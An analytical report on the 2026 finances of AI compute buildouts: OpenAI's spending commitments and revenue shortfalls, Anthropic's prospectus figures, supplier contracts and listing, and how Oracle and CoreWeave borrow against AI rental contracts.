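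The $1.4 trillion was Sam Altman's estimate of the lifetime cost of OpenAI's deals, which varied a lot in how firm they were. OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of capacity from Oracle over roughly five years and $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. But its agreement with Nvidia for 10 gigawatts of equipment was only a letter of intent. AMD was to supply another 6 gigawatts of chips, and Broadcom was to help build 10 gigawatts of chips to OpenAI's own design. Adding these deals together can count the same capacity twice, because the data centres Oracle builds for OpenAI may use chips from the Nvidia, AMD or Broadcom deals.

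The February target of $600 billion was less than half the total in the late-2025 plan, but it covered fewer years. The older plan averaged $175 billion a year. If the new one ran from 2026 to 2030, it averaged $120 billion, a cut of about a third. The $856 billion in the July presentation averages $171 billion a year, close to the late-2025 figure. Part of the 43% rise from February to July may come from counting more kinds of spending. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that OpenAI described the first figure as compute and the second as computing power and infrastructure.

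The $750 billion is the closest of the five figures to a legal obligation. The Oracle and Microsoft contracts account for $550 billion, and Amazon's for another $138 billion after an extension in February 2026, although some of that spending falls after 2030. It is unclear how much OpenAI could cancel or postpone. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026), critics have questioned the reliability of OpenAI's "non-binding spending commitments".

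### The revenue needed to pay for it

When OpenAI presented the February plan, it had already beaten its 2025 revenue target of $10 billion by bringing in $13.1 billion. It projected revenue of more than $280 billion for 2030, and raised that to $350 billion in the July presentation. By December it was also forecasting that revenue would triple in 2027.

| Forecast from | Starting revenue | Projected revenue | Growth needed per year |
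|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $13.1 billion in 2025 | More than $280 billion in 2030 | At least 84% |
| July 2026 | About $36 billion in 2026 | $350 billion in 2030 | 77% |
| Late 2026 | $35 billion in 2026 | $105 billion in 2027 | 200% |

If OpenAI's revenue reaches $105 billion in 2027, it would have to grow 49% a year to reach $350 billion in 2030. If revenue is $50 billion in 2027 instead, it would have to grow 91% a year. Much of the long-range forecast therefore depends on 2027 revenue.

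With steady growth between those two points, revenue from 2026 to 2030 would total about $880 billion. That is only slightly more than the $856 billion planned for computing and infrastructure, which excludes staff and all other costs. OpenAI expected negative free cash flow of $278 billion over the five years, which outside funding would have to cover.

In May the same projection had been about $305 billion. Stan explains that OpenAI's cash burn can fall while its planned spending rises because partners finance much of the construction. Oracle, for example, has borrowed to build sites for OpenAI. This delays the cost to OpenAI, but the partners expect to recover their money from its future payments.

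OpenAI's cash burn in 2026 has been much higher than planned. In February the company forecast about $25 billion for the year, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026), citing reporting by The Information. By December the forecast was $45 billion, with another $40 billion in 2027. If OpenAI's July projection of $278 billion over five years still holds, that leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030. But that projection predates the latest increase, so the total may have risen too.

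### Third-quarter results and two figures of $70 billion

OpenAI's revenue grew by about half between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $10 billion. Its operating loss grew more slowly, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, down from $2.50 a quarter earlier, but the loss still grew because costs rose by about $4.1 billion and revenue by only $3.3 billion. The $10.9 billion appears to leave out the shares that OpenAI gives employees. With those shares included, the loss was about $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

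In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI's revenue run rate was nearly $70 billion. In early December, the Wall Street Journal reported that it was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. If both figures were right, OpenAI's sales would have fallen by more than a quarter in two months.

The reports probably used different accounting methods. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share. Madison Mills of Axios reported in October, citing unnamed sources, that the $70 billion figure came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). The figure was $50 billion by OpenAI's own method.

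Exame's *Receita da OpenAI se aproxima de US$ 50 bilhões, diz Financial Times* (2026) explains the larger number. Investors had adjusted OpenAI's run rate upwards to about $40 billion in August. OpenAI then told them it had grown by more than 70%, which brings the adjusted figure to $68 billion or more. Reports differ on which sales investors added. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) says a source told CNBC that the adjustment counted gross revenue from partnerships with companies such as Nvidia, while the other reports mention cloud companies.

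The quarterly results also support the lower figure. If the run rate is one month's revenue times twelve, a $70 billion run rate would mean OpenAI earned $5.8 billion in September. That would leave $4.2 billion for July and August together, less per month than it earned in the second quarter, even though its business was growing. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said publicly in November that the run rate had been close to $50 billion at the end of the third quarter.

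The second figure of $70 billion was a target. In early October OpenAI told investors it expected a run rate of at least that much by the end of the year, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026). Reaching it from $50 billion at the end of September required 40% growth in three months. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries the Wall Street Journal's December report, says November's figure was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. The two accounts are consistent, since steady growth towards the target would have passed $63 billion at the end of November, and $50 billion is about 20% below that.

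OpenAI can miss this target and still come close to its 2026 revenue forecast. At a run rate of $50 billion, the last quarter would bring in about $12.5 billion, which would put the total for the last three quarters at about $29 billion. The first quarter would have needed to contribute just under $6 billion for the year to reach $35 billion.

The bigger problem is earning $105 billion in 2027. If OpenAI started the year with a run rate of $70 billion, that rate would have to grow by between 6 and 7% a month. If it started at $50 billion, the rate would have to grow by almost 12% a month, reaching around $190 billion by the end of the year.

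The Journal's sources largely blamed the slowdown on the lacklustre debut of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. Sales had surged after GPT-6 came out in September, but neither consumers nor businesses then increased their spending as much as OpenAI had expected. Competition has also grown. OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers, and Google's Neon model has been gaining market share since late November (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

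Two flat months after a surge are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI has other ways to grow. Its business from companies doubled in the third quarter, and advertising in ChatGPT, introduced in 2026, has reached $3 billion a year. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, or 8.5% of weekly users, so more than a billion people use it without paying. But advertising is only about 6% of the run rate, and serving those free users takes computing power.

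### Does more compute bring more revenue?

OpenAI justifies ordering so far ahead by arguing that a shortage of compute limits its revenue. With more chips, it could serve more customers, relax usage limits and sell products that need a lot of computing. It could also run more experiments and larger training runs, which should produce better models and attract more customers. In January 2026 Friar pointed out that OpenAI's computing capacity and annualised revenue had both roughly tripled each year since 2023.

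That pattern would look much the same whether more chips increased OpenAI's sales or rising sales let it rent more chips. The company's decisions when it was short of capacity are more informative. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5 first to subscribers paying $200 a month because, Altman said, it had run out of GPUs. A month later it limited how many images people could make with ChatGPT after demand for a new image tool exceeded its capacity.

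Sora was a bigger sacrifice. OpenAI launched the video generator as a social app in September 2025, and people downloaded it a million times in less than five days. In December Disney agreed to let Sora users make videos with its characters and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Three months later OpenAI announced that it would close Sora to free computing power for other work, and the Disney deal collapsed. Generating a video takes far more computing than answering a typical text question, so OpenAI could earn more by using the same chips to serve business customers, or use them to help train its next model.

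Closing Sora is good evidence that OpenAI was short of chips in March 2026, but weaker evidence that more chips would have paid for themselves. A company with plenty of capacity might also close a product that costs too much to run. The closure also doesn't justify any particular order for 2030, because chips delivered then could not have relieved a shortage in 2026.

OpenAI's argument faced a harder test in the autumn of 2026. By Patel's estimate, the company's capacity was on course to more than double during the year. Sales jumped when GPT-6 came out, then stalled after GPT-6.2 a few months later. If serving capacity had been the main limit on revenue, adding capacity should have raised sales whichever model customers were using. During those two months, what customers thought of the product seems to have mattered more. More compute may still lead to better models over several years, but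 a company cannot count on each release to raise revenue on schedule.

The timing matters because a fall in sales would reduce OpenAI's revenue more than its payments to suppliers. If revenue came in 20% below forecast each year from 2026 to 2030 and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would take in about $176 billion less. The outside funding it needs would rise by more than 60%, from $278 billion to $454 billion.

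If demand fell short, OpenAI could reduce its losses by subletting capacity, delaying sites or using idle chips for research. It would also save some of the cost of serving the customers it had expected. But subletting would bring in little if demand for AI was weak across the industry, especially if several chipmakers had counted on the same orders from OpenAI, as Altman has warned.

### The autumn funding round

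Early in 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round that valued it at $852 billion. Of the first $110 billion, Amazon committed $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Amazon and Nvidia are also OpenAI's suppliers, so their $80 billion is weaker evidence that they believe its forecasts than money from investors that don't sell to it.

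OpenAI found its next funding round much harder to raise. In September it set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* reports that two investors told Reuters OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion. OpenAI later cut the target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had received about $11 billion by 6 November, but in early December it was still trying to raise the rest and had given investors more time.

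Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, a Bloomberg report, attributes the cut partly to falling AI shares, worries about infrastructure spending, and fears that the US midterm elections would make it harder to build data centres. The Journal's report of the flat run rate cannot have caused the cut, because it came weeks later. But investors were also uneasy about OpenAI's own figures. TechCentral.ie reports that critics complained about ambiguous annualised revenue as well as the non-binding commitments.

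OpenAI also delayed its public listing until the first half of 2027. It had filed confidentially in June, and many people expected it to list in the autumn. Anthropic raised at least $81 billion from its own listing in November. Dina notes that borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because it has no credit rating from the major agencies. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment towards AI improves quickly.

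Raising $20 billion instead of $30 billion means OpenAI can rent 0.7 to 1 gigawatt less compute for a year, at Patel's estimate of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year. At the lower valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI also has to give up more of the company for each chip it rents, although that valuation is still 47% above the one in March.

OpenAI can get through 2027 without the money. It said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, about three times the cash it expects to burn next year. The payments due for computing capacity from 2028 depend much more on new funding. OpenAI may have to negotiate for that capacity in 2027, before anyone knows whether its revenue will triple.

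Doubts about OpenAI's revenue can also make it harder for its partners to raise money. After the Journal's report, SoftBank shares fell 7% in Tokyo, and shares in CoreWeave, a neocloud that supplies OpenAI, fell 12%. Nvidia fell 8%, though its chief executive had faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before. SoftBank and CoreWeave need outside capital to invest in OpenAI or build capacity for it, and a lower share price makes that capital more expensive.

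## Anthropic: growth faster than the capacity it had ordered

OpenAI ended 2026 with sales below its own forecast, while Anthropic spent much of the year short of capacity because it had ordered too little for the customers it had. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, made its finances public, and amendments on 2 and 10 November added third-quarter results and contract details. By then Anthropic had committed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute.

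### A plan for tenfold growth

Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, when its revenue was at most a few hundred million dollars a quarter, it therefore ordered much of the capacity it used in the first half of 2026. Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage had grown about 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first quarter.

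Growing 80-fold in a year means tripling every quarter. Anthropic's run rate rose at that pace, but the revenue in its accounts grew more slowly.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth from previous quarter | The same growth for a year | Compute expense | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.1 billion | | | $2.9 billion | $0.70 |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | 2.3-fold | About 30-fold | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
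| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | 2.4-fold | 36-fold | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | 1.5-fold | 4.6-fold | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

The third-quarter figures come from *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter's reading of the first amendment. Most of the other figures come from subtracting known quarters from longer periods. The top row is approximate because the 2025 totals are Wall Street Journal figures quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

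A forecast of tenfold growth was fairly accurate for the year as a whole. By the end of October, Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica*. At that rate, revenue would be about $20 billion in the fourth quarter and $53 billion for the year, between 11 and 12 times the 2025 total. Much of the surprise was that growth was fastest in the first half.

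But timing does not explain why Anthropic was still short of chips in the third quarter, when growth had fallen well below the planned rate. Cautious ordering is a better explanation, because a company that orders for the 10th percentile of possible demand should expect to run short about nine times out of ten. Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario near that percentile, so that it could still pay its bills if demand disappointed (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

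Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, became a hit in 2025, and that the company had to limit free use of its products and raise some prices. In 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that demand had put "inevitable strain" on its systems, which made Claude slower and less reliable at peak hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power*.

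### Most of the compute went to research

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divides that spending between serving customers and everything else.

| | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute bill | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
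| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Share spent on serving, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Sales, for comparison | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts research spending on computing and infrastructure in the same six months much higher, at $9.7 billion. That cannot be right, because Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute for all purposes. The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research and development budget, including staff. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss imply total costs of about $17 billion. Subtracting the cost of serving customers and roughly $3.1 billion for partner fees and marketing leaves $11.5 billion for research,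 administration and other costs, which is enough to cover a $9.7 billion research budget.

While Anthropic was limiting how much customers could use its models, at least two-thirds of its compute spending went to work other than serving them. The shortage therefore resulted partly from how managers divided the chips. The company describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" but does not disclose how it divides that resource. A developer that moved most of its research chips to serving customers would risk having a worse model to sell the next year.

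Anthropic has used little of its investors' money so far. It had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, partly because its suppliers had paid for most of the data centres. The $104 billion net loss it reported for the first nine months is mostly an accounting charge. The convertible notes it had issued to investors rose in value as the company did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss.

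### Why revenue per dollar of compute rises and falls

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The company links this rise to buying capacity far in advance.

Suppose a developer rents 100 chips for $100 a month and sets aside 30 for customers. If customers need only 15, the other 15 sit idle. When demand doubles, revenue doubles, but the bill is still $100. If demand keeps growing, the developer can raise prices, restrict free use and favour the customers who pay most. When another 100 chips arrive, the bill doubles at once, and revenue per dollar spent on chips falls until enough customers use the new ones.

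Anthropic's ratio rose because revenue per dollar spent on serving paying customers grew from $1.14 in the first half of 2025 to $6.84 a year later, even though the share of the compute budget that went to serving fell. Likely reasons for the growth include fuller use of the chips, more efficient models and customers who pay more per chip, but Anthropic doesn't publish enough to separate their effects.

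The ratio also looks better because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud partners as revenue, as described in the previous section. Partner fees and marketing together equalled 19% of revenue in the first half. Subtracting that full 19% would lower the second-quarter ratio from $2.08 to about $1.70.

In the third quarter, revenue per dollar of compute spending fell to $1.72, because compute costs rose by 77% and revenue by only 47%. Just over half of the compute bill, $5.0 billion, was for capacity bought under short-term commitments, which Anthropic said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity. It did not say how much more, but a premium of about 50% would account for the whole fall. Without that premium, the short-term capacity would have cost $3.3 billion, the total bill would have been about $8.2 billion, and revenue per dollar would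 have stayed at $2.08.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to the short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching charitable donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. But its adjusted operating margin also fell, from 19% to 15%, mainly because of the short-term compute. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) quotes the company as expecting to use more of it in the near term.

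The shortage may also have slowed sales, but it is not the only explanation. Thezvi argues that Anthropic struggled because customers disliked several of its models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. It also mentions claims that business use tends to be weak in the third quarter.

### Who supplies the capacity

After running short of compute in late 2025, Anthropic signed dozens of contracts. Its minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $314 billion nine months later. The terms below are from Tom's Hardware, except that the Google commitment is the larger figure from the November amendment, as given in Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

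| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, leased | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, with more capacity from 2027 | Only after a default |
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other |
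| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Serious breach, or missed delivery or availability targets |
| Lambda | Nvidia | $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not secure its building in time; otherwise serious breach or late delivery |
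| AMD | AMD | More than $20 billion expected | From 2027 | Serious breach |
| Google and other TPU suppliers | TPUs | $125–150 billion expected | Delivery 2028 to 2031 | Not disclosed |

Anthropic must make minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. Its two agreements with SpaceX are much easier to leave. Together they cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, but Anthropic could leave both by the end of May 2027. If it did, it would owe at most $25 billion from October 2026 until then, about a fifth of the headline amount.

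SpaceX probably also supplied much of the expensive short-term compute. It earned $5.03 billion in the third quarter from "Customer B", which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic. This nearly matches the $5.0 billion in Anthropic's accounts. Cape Fear Advisors notes that neither company's filing connects the two figures, but expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX first when cheaper long-term capacity arrives.

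That cheaper capacity may come late. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding money, a site or permits, or are contracts that one side can already end. Nscale, for instance, has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the financing. Anthropic expects to pay $4.3 billion of that total before October 2027. It could therefore be free to leave SpaceX months before it knows whether some of the replacements will be built.

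The $4.3 billion also suggests that the conditional amount leaves out SpaceX. At full price, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $12.4 billion from June to September 2027 alone, all of it after Anthropic could have left the deal. So Anthropic may be able to cut its spending by more than the $213.8 billion implies, unless its overall total already leaves out the later SpaceX payments.

Broadcom's leases are the largest commitment and have unusual financing. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are lending $63 billion to a new company, which will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic from 2027. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of what is still owed, Broadcom makes up the difference. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) puts Broadcom's maximum loss at about $43 billion. The leases are hard to cancel, and an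 analyst at the credit-rating agency KBRA warned that TPUs would be harder to rent to somebody else than Nvidia chips, because fewer developers can use them.

Anthropic is also changing how it orders compute. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it secures data centre space early but delays committing to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". Outside partners provide the land, power and buildings. Anthropic can then forecast its needs for chips, the more expensive part, over a shorter period. This works only if chips are available when the building is ready, and in 2026 chips were scarcer than data centre space. Anthropic also wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it compute, own shares in it and compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that all three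 could "prioritize their own compute needs".

Muppidi and Huang write that Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027. Dylan Patel forecast much more. He expected Anthropic to pass 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach about 35 by the end of 2027. If Anthropic has only 7 gigawatts by then, OpenAI would need about 28 to meet his forecast.

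### Four published totals

Between September and November, news reports gave four different totals for Anthropic's commitments. Most of the increase came from counting existing contracts that earlier totals had left out, though Anthropic also signed new ones.

| Total | Date published | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | 29 September | Six suppliers, from a confidential draft of the prospectus |
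| Up to $807 billion | 26 October | Every deal with a stated amount in the public prospectus, including estimates |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | Anthropic's updated total |

The first total comes from a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. It combines $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI unit, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and $20 billion for AMD. Reuters reported that about 80% of the total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, which equals the combined share of Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

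By the time of the public prospectus, the SpaceX, Microsoft and Google contracts had grown by a combined $53 billion. Adding Nscale, Lambda and up to $150 billion of future TPU purchases brings the total to $807 billion. MarketWatch published that figure as an estimate of potential spending, and Tom's Hardware calculated a range of $782 billion to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions against treating the $807 billion as a fixed liability, because it combines contracts with very different terms.

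Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion excludes the future TPUs and the AMD deal, which have no fixed price, so it is not simply a later version of the $807 billion. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) gives $150 billion to $175 billion for all such arrangements. Adding these would take the total above $1 trillion. Of the $895.4 billion, the seven suppliers with stated commitments account for $644 billion at most, so the other $250 billion or more must be for smaller suppliers, buildings and other leases, some of which run until 2045.

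The last increase, to $900.9 billion, is small. Of that total, Anthropic expects to incur $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The 2030 figure is more useful than the total for judging whether Anthropic can afford its plans.

### Amodei's argument for ordering less

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic did not buy more compute if he expected AI to become so powerful so soon. Amodei answered that a small error in the timing could ruin the company. Its revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. If that continued, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could in theory order $1 trillion a year of compute to match.

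Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that even with revenue of $800 billion, "there's no hedge on Earth" that would save a company that had bought that much compute. If growth came a year late, Anthropic would owe $1 trillion with revenue of $100 billion. If revenue grew fivefold each year instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion. Amodei added that some competitors "don't really understand the risks they're taking", which The Decoder took as a likely reference to OpenAI.

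Amodei's example is a good argument against ordering as if an extreme trend will continue, but it doesn't settle how cautious to be. Under the newsvendor rule, if idle chips are worth nothing, a company should order enough to meet the percentile of forecast demand that equals its profit margin on sales. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic kept 12% of its revenue after serving costs, which gives the 12th percentile, very close to the one Amodei named. A year later it kept 85%, which gives the 85th. Allowing for partner fees and marketing lowers that only to about the 82nd.

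The right amount to order under the rule had therefore changed completely within a year, which is less time than Anthropic usually needs to obtain capacity. But the 85% margin overstates how much it should have ordered, because it is an average from a period of shortage, when Anthropic could choose the most profitable uses for its chips. Extra capacity would have gone to less profitable customers or forced Anthropic to cut prices. The rule also leaves out the risk of bankruptcy, which worried Amodei most.

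The third quarter gives a rough idea of what his caution cost. If the short-term premium was 50%, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion more than it would have under long-term contracts. It also lost an unknown amount of business during the shortage. If it had instead signed five-year contracts for the same capacity and demand had then disappeared, it would have owed $3.3 billion a quarter, or $66 billion in all, for chips it did not need. Paying the premium for a few quarters was a reasonable way to avoid that risk.

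Renting chips at short notice works only if somebody has some to spare. SpaceX did in 2026, for reasons covered in a later section, but Anthropic could not have counted on that when it placed its orders in 2024 and 2025. If no large block of chips had been available, Anthropic would have had to turn away many more customers or take chips from research.

### What the November listing raised

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. It priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed the first day at $97.17, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The offering raised $81.3 billion, of which about $2 billion went to the co-founders for shares they sold and roughly $79.4 billion went to Anthropic before fees. The banks also had an option to sell more shares, which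 would lift the total to about $93.5 billion.

Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the same price (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026)). All seven supply the industry, so, as with Amazon's and Nvidia's investments in OpenAI, their investment is weaker evidence for Anthropic's forecasts than the public offering is.

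Investors became more cautious before the listing. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and to as little as $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic could still raise far more than OpenAI did that autumn.

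### What happens if growth slows

Anthropic has made much firmer commitments to its suppliers than its customers have made to it. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June customers had signed contracts for $10.8 billion of future services. Even if Anthropic delivered all of that within a year, it would cover only 15% of the $70.7 billion in compute and other commitments due over the twelve months from October. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who agree to fixed minimum spending over several years.

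Cape Fear Advisors calculated two revenue paths for those twelve months. If sales keep growing at the third quarter's pace, revenue will total $193.6 billion. On the slowdown path, it will total $81.7 billion, only $11 billion more than the payments due. The slowdown figures match quarterly growth that keeps shrinking by about two-thirds, as it did between the second and third quarters. That path already looks too pessimistic, because it implies annualised revenue of only about $78 billion in the fourth quarter, below October's run rate of $81 billion.

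Anthropic now has enough money to get through a long stall in revenue growth. If its revenue stayed at $81 billion a year until the end of 2030, it would take in about $344 billion. Partner fees and marketing would use $65 billion of that if they kept their present share, and after paying its $451.6 billion of commitments, Anthropic would be $173 billion short. Its cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus the proceeds of the listing and private sale, total about $237 billion. That would cover the shortfall and leave roughly $15 billion a year for staff and other costs, which ran at about $10 billion a year in the first half.

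A fall in revenue would be much more dangerous. If sales dropped by half and stayed there, the shortfall would be about $312 billion, more than all the cash. Anthropic could leave SpaceX and might escape some of the conditional contracts, but it would still owe Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Borrowing would also cost more. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic can pay for part of its Broadcom leases with up to $42 billion of notes that convert into shares. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but the rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses the revenue conditions.

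## Oracle and CoreWeave: borrowing against AI contracts

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can use profits from older businesses to pay for much of the capacity they rent to AI developers. Oracle, a database company that became one of OpenAI's main suppliers, and CoreWeave, a neocloud, depend far more on lenders, and they borrow against their customers' rental contracts. A developer's forecast of its own needs can therefore lead its supplier to take on debt to a group of banks.

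### From forecast to loan

A developer estimates how much compute it will need and signs a contract to rent it, usually for several years. The cloud provider adds the contract to its backlog and shows it to lenders as evidence of future income. It draws the loan in stages while it buys and installs the chips. The developer normally starts paying once the capacity works, and the provider uses those payments to repay the loan. In July 2025, for example, CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion to buy and maintain equipment for a long-term agreement with OpenAI, according to Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that represented the lenders.

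CoreWeave ties each of these loans to particular customer contracts, and a loan can cover 70 to 100% of the spending, according to Toyo Keizai's *エヌビディアも出資するAIクラウドのコアウィーブが｢無担保社債に頼らない資金計画｣を提示* (2026). The chips and the contract secure the loan. Interest rates are lowest when the customer has an investment-grade credit rating and highest when it is an AI laboratory.

Suppose a landlord spends $10 billion on equipment for one developer. It borrows $8.5 billion at 9.5% and repays it in five equal annual payments of $2.2 billion. The developer pays $3.5 billion a year in rent and running the site costs $0.7 billion, so the landlord can pay its lenders and keep $0.6 billion. With a safer customer, it might borrow at 6% and save $0.2 billion a year, nearly 6% of the rent.

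| What goes wrong | Who loses first | Who may lose next |
|---|---|---|
| The customer cannot pay | The landlord, which needs a new tenant | The lenders, if the new rent does not cover the loan |
| The site is late | The landlord, which owes interest but collects no rent, and the customer, which lacks the capacity | The lenders, if the customer cancels |
| Chips lose value during the contract | The customer, which pays more than the market price | The landlord, if the customer stops paying |
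| Chips lose value after the contract | The landlord | The lenders, if the loan outlasts the contract |

In the example, a three-month delay would cost the landlord $0.2 billion in interest and postpone almost $0.9 billion of rent. A customer that has paid in advance can also lose money if the landlord fails.

Lenders have recently accepted more of the risk in the last row. In August 2026 CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan that lasts about five years, although the contracts behind it average only three. CoreWeave described this as a sign of lenders' confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's chips. In return, the lenders charge 5.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026).

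If the customer in the example left after three years, the landlord would still owe $3.9 billion, while its chips would be worth about $3.7 billion if they had lost 28% of their value each year. To keep up its payments, the landlord would need a new tenant paying at least 83% of the old rent.

### Oracle's backlog and OpenAI

Oracle had a backlog of $638 billion at the end of May 2026. Bank of America's analysts estimated that more than half of it, at least $319 billion, came from OpenAI, according to Artvoice's *ORCL Stock Is Down Despite A Record Quarter*. The estimate is consistent with OpenAI's agreement to buy about $300 billion of capacity.

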